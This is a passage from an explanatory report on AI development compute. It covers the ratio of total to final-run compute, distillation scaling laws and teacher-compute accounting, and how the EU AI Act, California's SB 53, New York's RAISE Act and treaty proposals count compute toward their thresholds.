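| Marin 32B | 6.44 trillion tokens | 1.09 trillion tokens | 0.17 | 85% | Smaller experiments, earlier models |
| SmolLM3 | 276,480 GPU-hours | 161,280 GPU-hours | 0.58 | 63% | Post-training and its trials |
| OLMo to OLMo 2 | 829 MWh | 543 MWh | 0.66 | 60% | Most post-training |
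| Olmo 3 | 1.49 million GPU-hours | 6.85 million GPU-hours | 4.6 | 18% | Data generation |
| Olmo 3 with data generation | 647 tonnes of CO2 | 3,432 tonnes of CO2 | 5.3 | 16% | Training of outside models |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.79 million GPU-hours | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown | Everything outside the final run |

The final-run shares of about 10% to 23% that Denain and Wu report for companies correspond to ratios of roughly 3.4 to 9.4. Most of the open projects have far lower ratios, partly because they count less. Company totals cover all research, whereas Marin's ratio of 0.17 includes only failed parts of one run.

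Open projects can also save compute by using published recipes, as Hugging Face did with Llama's design. Marin took its model's dimensions from OLMo 2 and most of its training data from a public collection, and it fixed the unstable loss with a technique other developers had recommended. A company trying to build the best model has fewer published results to copy and must run more of the experiments itself.

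Small teams also have strong reasons not to abandon a run. Marin's developers say they avoid starting from scratch on principle. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a single researcher kept the run going all summer while working mostly on other projects. A company with many research groups can train several large models and release only the best.

Scale doesn't explain the gap between Marin and Olmo 3, because their largest models both have 32 billion parameters and trained on similar amounts of text (6.4 trillion tokens for Marin and about 5.5 trillion in pre-training for Olmo 3). Marin only made a base model, while Ai2 built new datasets for every stage, trained reasoning models and developed its own reinforcement learning software. Ai2 also recorded its experiments far more completely, so we can't tell from the published figures how much of the gap comes from this additional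 work rather than from fuller records.

Olmo 3's final-run share of 18% lies within Denain and Wu's range for companies, and Morrison and colleagues take this as a sign that such a share is typical of modern language models. The match is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 is a single model family from a research institute and the other figures cover whole companies. Olmo 3 does show that a project can spend most of its compute outside the final run, even without the unrelated research that inflates a company's total.

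## How much capability can a model take from compute spent on other models?

A model (the student) that learns from another model (the teacher) can reach a given performance with less compute of its own. In pre-training experiments the saving is modest, and the student does about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1.3 to 2 times the compute. In post-training the saving can be far larger, because a short run on the teacher's worked answers can replace much of a long run of reinforcement learning. How much of the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total depends on the accounting method.

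### How a teacher's compute reaches a student

A teacher can improve a student through output probabilities, generated text, grades or generated tasks.

The most direct way for a student model to gain capability from a teacher's compute is to train on the teacher's output probabilities. In ordinary pre-training, the student sees only which token came next at each position in a text. If a sentence begins "She opened the" and continues with "door", training raises the probability of "door", although "window" and "letter" would also fit. A teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the student learns about all the possible continuations. It learns more from each token without using more compute of its own per token. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) calls this token-level distillation.

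If this explanation is right, a teacher should help most where the next token is hard to predict. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers sorted web text by how uncertain a GPT-2 medium model was about each next token, then trained GPT-2 small models on each portion with and without a teacher. The models with a teacher reached the same loss in fewer steps on every portion, and the saving was largest on the least predictable text.

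A student model can train on text generated by a teacher model as if it were ordinary data. Each token carries less information than a full set of probabilities, but the developer needs only the text, so the method also works with closed models that are available only as a paid service.

A student model learns from another model's grades through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that a developer may generate millions of answers just to train a reward model. OpenAI researchers partly credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier". In on-policy distillation, which combines grades with probabilities, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it.

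The influence of generated tasks is the hardest to measure. Kimi K2's developers used models to create practice environments for post-training, including tool descriptions, tasks and grading rubrics. A rubric takes very few FLOP to write but can steer a long run of reinforcement learning, so its FLOP count is a poor measure of its influence.

### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured what output probabilities are worth. At Apple, they trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The formula they fitted predicts the student's loss:

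L_S = L_T + (1 / L_T^c) × [1 + (L_T / (d × L_0))^(1/f)]^(−g × f) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. L_0 is the loss a student of the same size would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N_S is the student's parameter count and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are fitted constants. The predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

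The last bracket resembles Hoffmann and colleagues' law for ordinary training. It shrinks as the student grows and sees more text, so a very large student with unlimited data would match the teacher's loss. A better teacher has a lower L_T, which lowers the student's loss, but it also raises the two factors before the bracket. Beyond a certain point, a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues explain it with a simplified mathematical model, in which a strong teacher uses part of its limited capacity on patterns that the student cannot represent, at the expense of patterns that the student can.

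The formula does not contain the teacher's size or its number of training tokens, which affect the student only through the teacher's loss. They do affect the bill:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The three terms are the student's training, the teacher's calculation of probabilities for every token the student sees, and the teacher's training. (The paper uses slightly more exact counts than 2 and 6.) Busbridge and colleagues searched for the split of compute across all three that gives the best student.

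| Student | Total budget up to about 10^21 FLOP | Total budget above about 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to about 3 billion parameters | Mostly the teacher's training | Half student training, half running the teacher, little on training the teacher |
| Over about 10 billion parameters | Mostly the student's training | Equal parts student training, running the teacher and training the teacher |

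With a large budget, the student trains on so many tokens that running the teacher on them becomes one of the main uses of compute. The best teacher is then only slightly larger than the student and trains on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because extra training improves a teacher without increasing the compute needed to run it. The right-hand column is a long extrapolation, since even a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 512 billion tokens takes only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/200 of the budgets in that column.

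When the compute budget must also cover a teacher that serves only one student, none of these splits gives a lower loss than using the whole budget for ordinary pre-training of the student. Distillation gives a lower loss if the teacher already exists or has other uses, but only up to a budget that grows with the student's size. Beyond that budget, ordinary training brings a model as close to the lowest loss possible for its size as distillation does.

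Busbridge and colleagues give two examples of the saving from distillation. A student with 500 million parameters reaches a loss of 2.4 with about three quarters of the compute that ordinary training needs, and one with 10 billion parameters reaches 2.2 with about half. The paper labels both figures as including the teacher's training, but it also finds that ordinary training always takes less compute when the teacher is counted. The figures therefore probably leave the teacher's training out. If so, each FLOP used to train the student replaced 1.3 to 2 FLOPs of ordinary training.

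### Stronger teachers and better students

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, reached a similar number by another method. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers, which ranged from 0.7 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens to 8 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The student learned from the real text and the teacher together:

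loss = (1 − α) × (loss on the actual next token) + α × (distance from the teacher's probabilities)

For each teacher, they tried six values of α and kept the best.

The largest gain in accuracy on 15 standard tests was 4.3% over ordinary training. Lu and Liu also trained ordinary models of the student's size on other amounts of text, so the gains can be converted into compute. An ordinary model would have needed about 80 billion tokens to match that accuracy. To match the best gains in predicting text, it would have needed about 70 billion tokens on the kind of text used in training and about 85 billion on other kinds. Training with the best teachers therefore matched ordinary training with 1.4 to 1.7 times the student's compute.

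Extra compute for the teacher didn't reliably increase the student's improvement. The 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens used 28 times the student's compute and improved the student's test accuracy by 2.8%. A teacher the same size as the student, also trained on 300 billion tokens, used 6 times the student's compute and improved accuracy by 4.3%. Even a teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed improved accuracy by 1.5%. The test scores are noisy, but the student's improvement at predicting unfamiliar text levelled off in the same way.

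Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, found a ceiling in post-training too. They trained five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, then used each one as a teacher for students of all five sizes. Their fitted law for the student's best result is

student's error ≈ 0.97 × N_S^−0.30 × N_T^0.27 × (teacher's error)^0.95

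where the sizes are in billions of parameters and N_T counts only up to the student's size. A 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% accuracy with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with a teacher of its own size, which is about what reinforcement learning on the student itself achieved. The 0.5-billion-parameter student did best with the 3-billion teacher, at 40.8%, and fell to 37.7% with the largest one.

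Every student that was larger than its teacher scored higher than the teacher. A useful teacher can therefore be trained with much less compute than its student, and a developer could run reinforcement learning on a small model and transfer the result to a large one.

### Reasoning from copied answers

The gains can be much larger when a student trains on a teacher's written reasoning. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from its R1 model. The score rose from 10% to 50.4% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 30.4% to 49% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. The distilled model also beat the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 22.5% on AIME and 46.7% on GPQA.

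Wani and colleagues estimate the distillation data at about 600 million tokens, so the student's extra training took about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.004% of the compute used to train the original Llama model. R1's long answers may have made the data larger, but even with ten times as many tokens the share would be only 0.04%.

The compute-heavy part of the work had already been done on other models. R1-Zero, a sibling of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, went from 10% to 71% on the same competition. According to Epoch AI, this reinforcement learning took about a fifth of the compute of the base model's pre-training, which would be roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The distilled Llama model only had to imitate existing solutions, although it scored lower.

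A student model's gain varies with the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the reasoning of three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this raised accuracy from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%. Training on the questions and bare answers raised it only to 3.4%, so most of the gain came from the reasoning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, training on the reasoning raised accuracy from 1% to between 12% and 16%, but bare answers alone raised it to 11%.

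*Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026), by contrast, reports that distillation improved question answering but barely changed performance in mathematics and code. The gain in question answering reversed when students trained on the same text too many times. A student that matches its teacher on one benchmark may therefore be well behind it on others.

No general law covers all these methods yet. Busbridge and colleagues tested only distillation from output probabilities and were unsure whether their findings apply to generated text. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) extends the work to different amounts of data, degrees of compression and forms of supervision, and notes that earlier studies covered only smaller models or single methods. Distilled models also distort estimates of how capability grows with training compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for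 AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves them out of its main fit.

### Synthetic data and teachers in released models

Epoch AI attributes 25% of phi-4's pre-training budget to data generation, but that figure covers only running GPT-4o. It excludes GPT-4o's own final run, for which Denain and Wu assumed 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The generator's share of total compute falls as the student grows and the generator stays about the same size. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, the generator accounted for 26.7% of the total for a 400-million-parameter model and 19% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. It had about a billion parameters in both cases, and the breakdown does not list the compute used for its original pre-training.

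*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) documents one of the largest known uses of synthetic data. DatologyAI, which prepared the training data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens: about 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code. The larger of its two data mixtures had 20 trillion tokens, so up to about 40% of it could have been synthetic. At the usual estimate of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, generating 8 trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP with 10 billion active parameters and ten times as much with 100 billion. Most of the web text rephrases pages written by people, so the generator's training presumably contributed less to it than it would to solutions the generator worked out itself.

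Behemoth, the teacher of the two smaller Llama 4 models, probably accounts for a larger share of the compute behind them. Epoch AI notes that Meta "codistilled" the mid-sized one, Maverick. Codistillation generally means that teacher and student train at the same time. The teacher calculates its probabilities once and both models learn from them, so producing the student's targets adds little compute. Behemoth's own training compute still counts, and it is spread over only two known students.

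### Counting the teacher's compute

An invented example shows how much the accounting matters. A student model with 10 billion parameters trains on 8 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of them generated by a teacher model. The teacher has 100 billion active parameters and took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

student's run: 6 × 10^10 × 8 × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

teacher's writing: 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

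lineage compute: 4.8 × 10^23 + 2 × 10^23 + 4 × 10^24 ≈ 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The student's run is about 10% of its lineage compute. The share changes a great deal with how much of the teacher one counts:

| What one counts | FLOP | Student's run as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The student's run | 4.8 × 10^23 | 100% |
| The run and the teacher's writing | 6.8 × 10^23 | 71% |
| The run, the writing and a tenth of the teacher's training | 1.1 × 10^24 | 44% |
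| The run, the writing and all of the teacher's training | 4.7 × 10^24 | 10% |

If the teacher supplied probabilities for all 8 trillion tokens instead of generating 1 trillion, running it would take 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the compute used to train the student. Lineage compute would rise to 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student's share would drop to 8%.

Busbridge and colleagues' results imply that a developer who wanted only this student and cared only about its loss would do at least as well by using the whole 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP for ordinary training. But that would take 78 trillion tokens of good text, which the developer may not have. The results also concern the prediction of ordinary text, and a developer may want the student to learn the teacher's reasoning.

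It is easy to leave costs out of such a calculation. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and used 3% of its teacher's training compute, so the two models together took 103%. Wani and colleagues claim that creating a distilled 8-billion-parameter model is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training an ordinary one. They compare 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP for distillation with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training Qwen3-8B. But the distilled model started from Qwen3-8B's weights, so its final run includes that pre-training, and distillation added only 0.05%. The teacher was a version of DeepSeek-R1, so the lineage also includes the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. That makes at least 5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 6,000 times the figure for distillation. (They also overstate the cost of running the teacher about 18 times, because they multiply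 by its total parameters instead of its active ones.)

### One teacher, many students

Suppose the teacher in the example writes a trillion tokens for each of ten students of the same size. The whole project takes about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the teacher's full compute is counted toward every student, each has a lineage of 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the ten lineages sum to 4.7 × 10^25, more than four times what the developer used. A lineage figure measures the compute that went into one student, directly or through the teacher, but adding the figures together counts the teacher ten times and so overstates the developer's total.

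Dividing the teacher's training compute equally among its ten students gives each a total of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and these totals sum to the compute actually spent. But each student's figure then depends on how many others there are, so an eleventh student would lower the figure for the first ten, even long after their release. Where a rule limits compute per model, a developer could also bring its large models under the limit by distilling a few dozen tiny ones.

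A third way is to divide the teacher's training compute in proportion to use. If the teacher wrote 1 trillion tokens for the student and 99 trillion for paying customers, the student would be assigned 1% of the teacher's training compute, or 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and its total would be 7.2 × 10^23. This suits a case like phi-4 and GPT-4o, where the teacher was already a commercial product. But outsiders rarely know how many tokens a model has served, and the student's share shrinks as customers use the teacher more, even though the student learned just as much from it.

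If another company trained the teacher and published its weights, the student's developer used only 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP, while the lineage total is still 4.7 × 10^24. The smaller figure is better for judging the developer's resources, and the larger one for judging how much compute the student's abilities rest on. Laws differ on whether they count any of the teacher's compute. Exempting open teachers would create a loophole, since a developer could publish its own teacher before distilling from it. If another company has also published the teacher's trillion tokens, the student's developer doesn't have to run the teacher, and its chip logs would show only the student's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

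## Can total development compute be estimated from the final run?

An analyst can make only a rough estimate. The simplest method is to estimate the compute used in the released model's final run and multiply it by a typical ratio of total to final-run compute. At the three companies whose accounts Denain and Wu studied, total research compute was between 3 and 10 times the compute of the final runs. An inspector can use that range to judge how many chips a project probably needed, but not to prove how much compute one developer used, because developers differ and a compute cap would change how they divide their compute.

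### Turning shares into multipliers

If final runs take a share s of a company's research spending, total research spending is 1/s times the spending on final runs. This multiplier is 1/0.096 ≈ 10.4 for OpenAI, 1/0.226 ≈ 4.4 for MiniMax and 1/0.123 ≈ 8.1 for Z.ai. At these ratios, a final run of 10^24 FLOP would imply total development compute between 4.4 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

These are ratios of money. They also work for chip-hours, as long as an hour costs about the same whatever the chip is doing. For FLOP they are too high if research uses chips less efficiently than final runs do. If r is the utilisation of research chips divided by the utilisation of chips in a final run, the multiplier for FLOP is

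1 + r × (1/s − 1)

The 1 stands for the final run, and the second term is everything else, scaled by r. If research chips achieve half the utilisation of a final run, the multipliers are:

OpenAI: 1 + 0.5 × 9.4 = 5.7

MiniMax: 1 + 0.5 × 3.4 = 2.7

Z.ai: 1 + 0.5 × 7.1 ≈ 4.6

The table shows what a final run of 10^24 FLOP would imply for different values of r.

| Ratio taken from | Total if r = 1 | Total if r = 0.5 | Total if r = 0.25 |
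| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 10.4 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| MiniMax | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Z.ai | 8.1 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

The value of one half is an assumption. Denain and Wu expect research to use chips less efficiently but don't say by how much, and the documented projects differ. Hugging Face's standard ablation for SmolLM3 used its chips slightly more efficiently than the main run, which would put r above 1, while the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 ran at a utilisation of about 1.4%. If r lies between 0.5 and 1, the total lies between 2.7 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, a nearly fourfold range.

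Errors in the shares widen the range further. If Hailuo 02's cost was at the top of its estimated range, MiniMax's final runs took 48% of its research spending, and the multiplier at half utilisation is 1.5. If Z.ai's share was half the published estimate, its multiplier at equal utilisation is about 16. The total for a final run of 10^24 FLOP could therefore be anywhere from 1.5 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a range based on only three companies.

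All of this assumes that the inspector knows the compute of the final run, but weights give at best a lower bound on it. Multiplying that bound by a typical ratio of total to final-run compute does not produce a lower bound on the total, since the developer may have used less compute than usual on experiments. The only multiplier that keeps the bound valid for every developer is 1, because total compute includes the final run by definition but may include little else.

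### A company's ratio and a model's ratio

Applying a company's yearly ratio to one model means assuming that each model's share of the experiments is proportional to the size of its final run, and there is little reason to expect that.

Several models often share the same experiments. Suppose a company uses 90 units of compute on experiments, 9 on the final run of a large model and 1 on the final run of a small one. Total compute is 10 times final-run compute, so applying this multiplier to the small model gives a total of 10 units. But if the company developed one recipe for both models, the small model might have needed all 90 units of experiments even without the large one, for a total of 91. If it reused a recipe that the company wanted for the large model anyway, its total could be close to 1.

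Estimating total development compute by applying a fixed multiplier to the final run can rank models in the wrong order. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run but probably more in total. A fixed multiplier would make GPT-4.5's total higher.

Some of a year's spending also serves future models, which matters when budgets grow quickly. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Suppose a company runs all its experiments a year before the final run they prepare for. If this year's model took 2 units of experiments last year and 1 unit for its final run, its true multiplier is 3. If compute grows fourfold a year, next year's model needs 8 units of experiments this year. The company's accounts for this year then show 8 units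 of experiments and 1 unit of final run, a multiplier of 9. Denain and Wu match spending with models released a quarter later, which corrects for only part of such a delay.

Unreleased models also raise the ratio of total development compute to final-run compute. A multiplier spreads the compute used for an unreleased teacher model over all the company's models, including those that were not distilled from it.

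A company's ratio can be far off when applied to another project. SmolLM3's documented total was 1.6 times its main run in GPU-hours, so even MiniMax's multiplier of 4.4 would overestimate it nearly threefold, though that total leaves out post-training trials. Olmo 3's documented multiplier of 5.6 is within the companies' range.

### Do followers need less outside compute?

Developers behind the leaders may need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu argue that leading companies have to test many plausible research directions, while followers can learn which ones worked. Just knowing that something is possible can help a follower decide where to put its effort. If this saves many experiments, followers should use a larger share of their research compute for final runs, and their multipliers should be smaller.

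The evidence from the three companies is inconclusive. MiniMax's final-run share is higher than OpenAI's, as the argument predicts, but that difference depends on the uncertain estimate for Hailuo, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

The final-run share is a poor test of the argument because copying can shrink the final run as well as the experiments. If a leader uses 9 units of compute on experiments and 1 on the final run, and a follower gets the same result with a third of each, both have a final-run share of 10%. Z.ai could therefore have used much less compute by learning from others and still have a share like OpenAI's. Something like this may have happened with Olmo 3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, partly thanks to distillation. Its developers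 still used 4.6 GPU-hours outside the final runs for every GPU-hour in them.

Followers have clearly caught up with few resources in some cases. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein structure prediction system, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information about it. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other companies produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1.

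Epoch AI still doubts that followers can make up for having a tenth of a leader's compute. Leaders copy from followers too, and a follower must work out which details matter and then train its own model, which takes months. It also needs its own reinforcement learning, since copied answers probably can't fully replace a model's practice on its own attempts. Epoch AI guesses that distillation may save several-fold, but MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that leading companies may be able to keep some innovations from spreading at all, through secrecy or private data.

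### How much compute does an innovation need?

The minimum compute a developer needs outside the final run depends on how much it takes to find and confirm an improvement. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the compute of the models trained for it and noted the hardware. The paper that introduced the transformer, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP because they only make the same calculations run faster, but testing them can require a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method of spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

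Barnett found that about half of the innovations could have been developed with at most eight H100s, or with at most the compute used to train GPT-2, about 10^21 FLOP. A hundred efforts of 10^21 FLOP each would add 10% to a final run of 10^24 FLOP. On these figures, a developer could build a good model with total development compute not far above that of the final run.

But the figures count only the experiments in the published papers. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier research each innovation built on, most later tests at larger scale, post-training, and anything companies kept secret. Among innovations that needed a significant number of FLOP, the compute used also rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, as much as the whole final run in the example above.

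The missing tests at larger scale matter most, because some innovations help large models far more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one ingredient of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. At small scale, the innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain.

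Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated to the amounts of compute used for training in 2023 and estimated that early transformers would have an advantage of about 350 times over LSTMs. Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and training tokens added a factor of 3.7 at that scale. The two changes together account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

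The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 350 is a long extrapolation, and better tuning of the LSTMs might reduce it. If the finding holds, though, a developer with little compute could test an important idea, see a modest gain and drop it. Conversely, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work well in small experiments and then scale poorly.

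The transformer shows how the findings of Barnett and of Gundlach and colleagues can both be right. Its inventors needed little compute to show that it worked, but most of its advantage appeared only in much larger models, and someone had to train those to discover it. A follower can skip that step by starting from a design that others have proved at scale, as Hugging Face did with Llama's. Even then, some problems show up only in the developer's own full-size run, like the one that made Hugging Face restart SmolLM3. The minimum for a follower is therefore probably much closer to Barnett's figures than the minimum for a leader, but no published work measures either one.

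### Planning with a multiplier

A multiplier is good enough for a planning estimate. DeepSeek-V3's final run took 2.788 million GPU-hours. Multiplying that by the companies' ratios of 4.4 to 10.4 would give a total of 12 to 29 million, the equivalent of 1,400 to 3,300 H800s running continuously for a year. An inspector could use this range to decide what size of cluster to look for, though nobody outside DeepSeek can check whether the true total falls within it.

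The ratios can also change over time. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI tools make researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI, so having more of one input makes additional units of the other more valuable. Ratios from 2024 and 2025 may therefore already be out of date.

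A cap would change them more abruptly. Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for innovations that take less compute to develop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past innovations may have favoured large models because developers were scaling up their compute. If so, researchers under a cap might turn to methods that work at small scale, and compute outside the final run could fall.

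The effect also depends on what the cap covers. Suppose a developer's models each took 10^25 FLOP to develop, including 2 × 10^24 for the final run, a ratio of 5. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP on any single run, the developer could halve the final run and use the difference for experiments. The total would still be 10^25, but an inspector who multiplied the new final run by 5 would estimate 5 × 10^24. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP on total development compute, the same developer might copy a published recipe, run few experiments and train a model with 4 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 5 × 10^23. The inspector would then estimate 2 × 10^24, twice the cap, when the actual total was half the cap.

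## Which compute do laws and proposed treaties count?

No law in force counts a model's total development compute. The European Union's rules come closest. They count the final run and the generation of private synthetic data, but leave out most experiments and the training of teacher models. California counts training and later modifications. The most detailed treaty draft sets a limit on each training run separately.

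A developer may train a model above the European or Californian compute threshold but then takes on extra duties. Only the treaty proposals cap compute.

### The thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is classed by default as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute counts. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

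Most American rules set their threshold at 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models above that threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, use the same threshold to define a frontier model.

The most detailed treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIRI. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those above 10^22. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a limit of 10^27.

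| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Generating synthetic data | Training the teacher | Failed runs | Ablations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes | Yes, unless the data is public | No | Probably not | No |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New York, RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | 10^26 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Separate test for students | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
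| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | Yes | No | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10^24 per run | Separate limit of 10^23 | No | Only as a run of its own | Only as runs of their own | Only as runs of their own |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10^27 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

The first three entries for the executive order follow Epoch AI, which describes its method as a plain sum of pre-training and post-training.

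### How the European Union counts

Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best ones.

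That rule can determine whether a model passes the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model with 100 billion active parameters. The model then generates 20 trillion tokens of practice answers, which takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on the best 2 trillion takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. Leaving out the compute used to generate the discarded answers would reduce the total to 8.6 × 10^24, below the threshold.

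The Commission lets developers leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it can be impossible to tell from other public data
- tests that don't improve the model, such as evaluations
- research that helps only through lessons that people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- the training of a parent model used in distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models
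- calculations that the chips repeat to save memory

Ablations fall under the third item. Failed training runs are not on the list, but a run that the developer abandons and restarts from scratch probably doesn't count either, since the final model also benefits only from what the developer learned. It is less clear whether all ten runs count when a developer trains ten complete models and releases the best. The other nine contributed nothing to the released weights, but the Commission's argument about the 100 samples also applies to them.

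The Commission defines compute more narrowly for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. It counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters, so compute used to generate synthetic data appears to count towards the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one.

Developers can estimate their compute from chip-hours and utilisation or from the model's design and training tokens. In their best judgement, the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that used 1.1 × 10^25. Outsiders could not detect the error, since even Epoch AI's best estimates may be off by a factor of 3.

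Synthetic data bought from another company makes the estimate harder. Microsoft would have to count the compute that GPT-4o used to write phi-4's training text, but a customer doesn't normally know how many active parameters a closed model has. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating this compute from the price of the service and the market price of compute. The estimate would seldom be accurate to within 30%, because the price of the service also includes the seller's profit. A study in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* calls for standard estimation methods, partly because complex model designs are difficult to measure.

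Developers must make the estimate before the main pre-training run starts. If they expect to pass 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. They can argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, but they bear the burden of proof, and the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for exemption. Under the guidelines, the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026.

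### Teachers and parents in the European rules

The Commission requires a developer who starts from an existing model's weights to count the compute that trained them, but it does not require a developer who distils from a teacher model's outputs to count the teacher's training. The total for DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B would therefore include Llama's pre-training, about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, but not the training of R1, the teacher model that taught it to reason.

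This exclusion is hard to reconcile with another part of the guidelines. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and treats everything the same developer does downstream of that run as part of the same model. It mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary, concludes that a distilled version's compute includes the original model's compute as well as its own.

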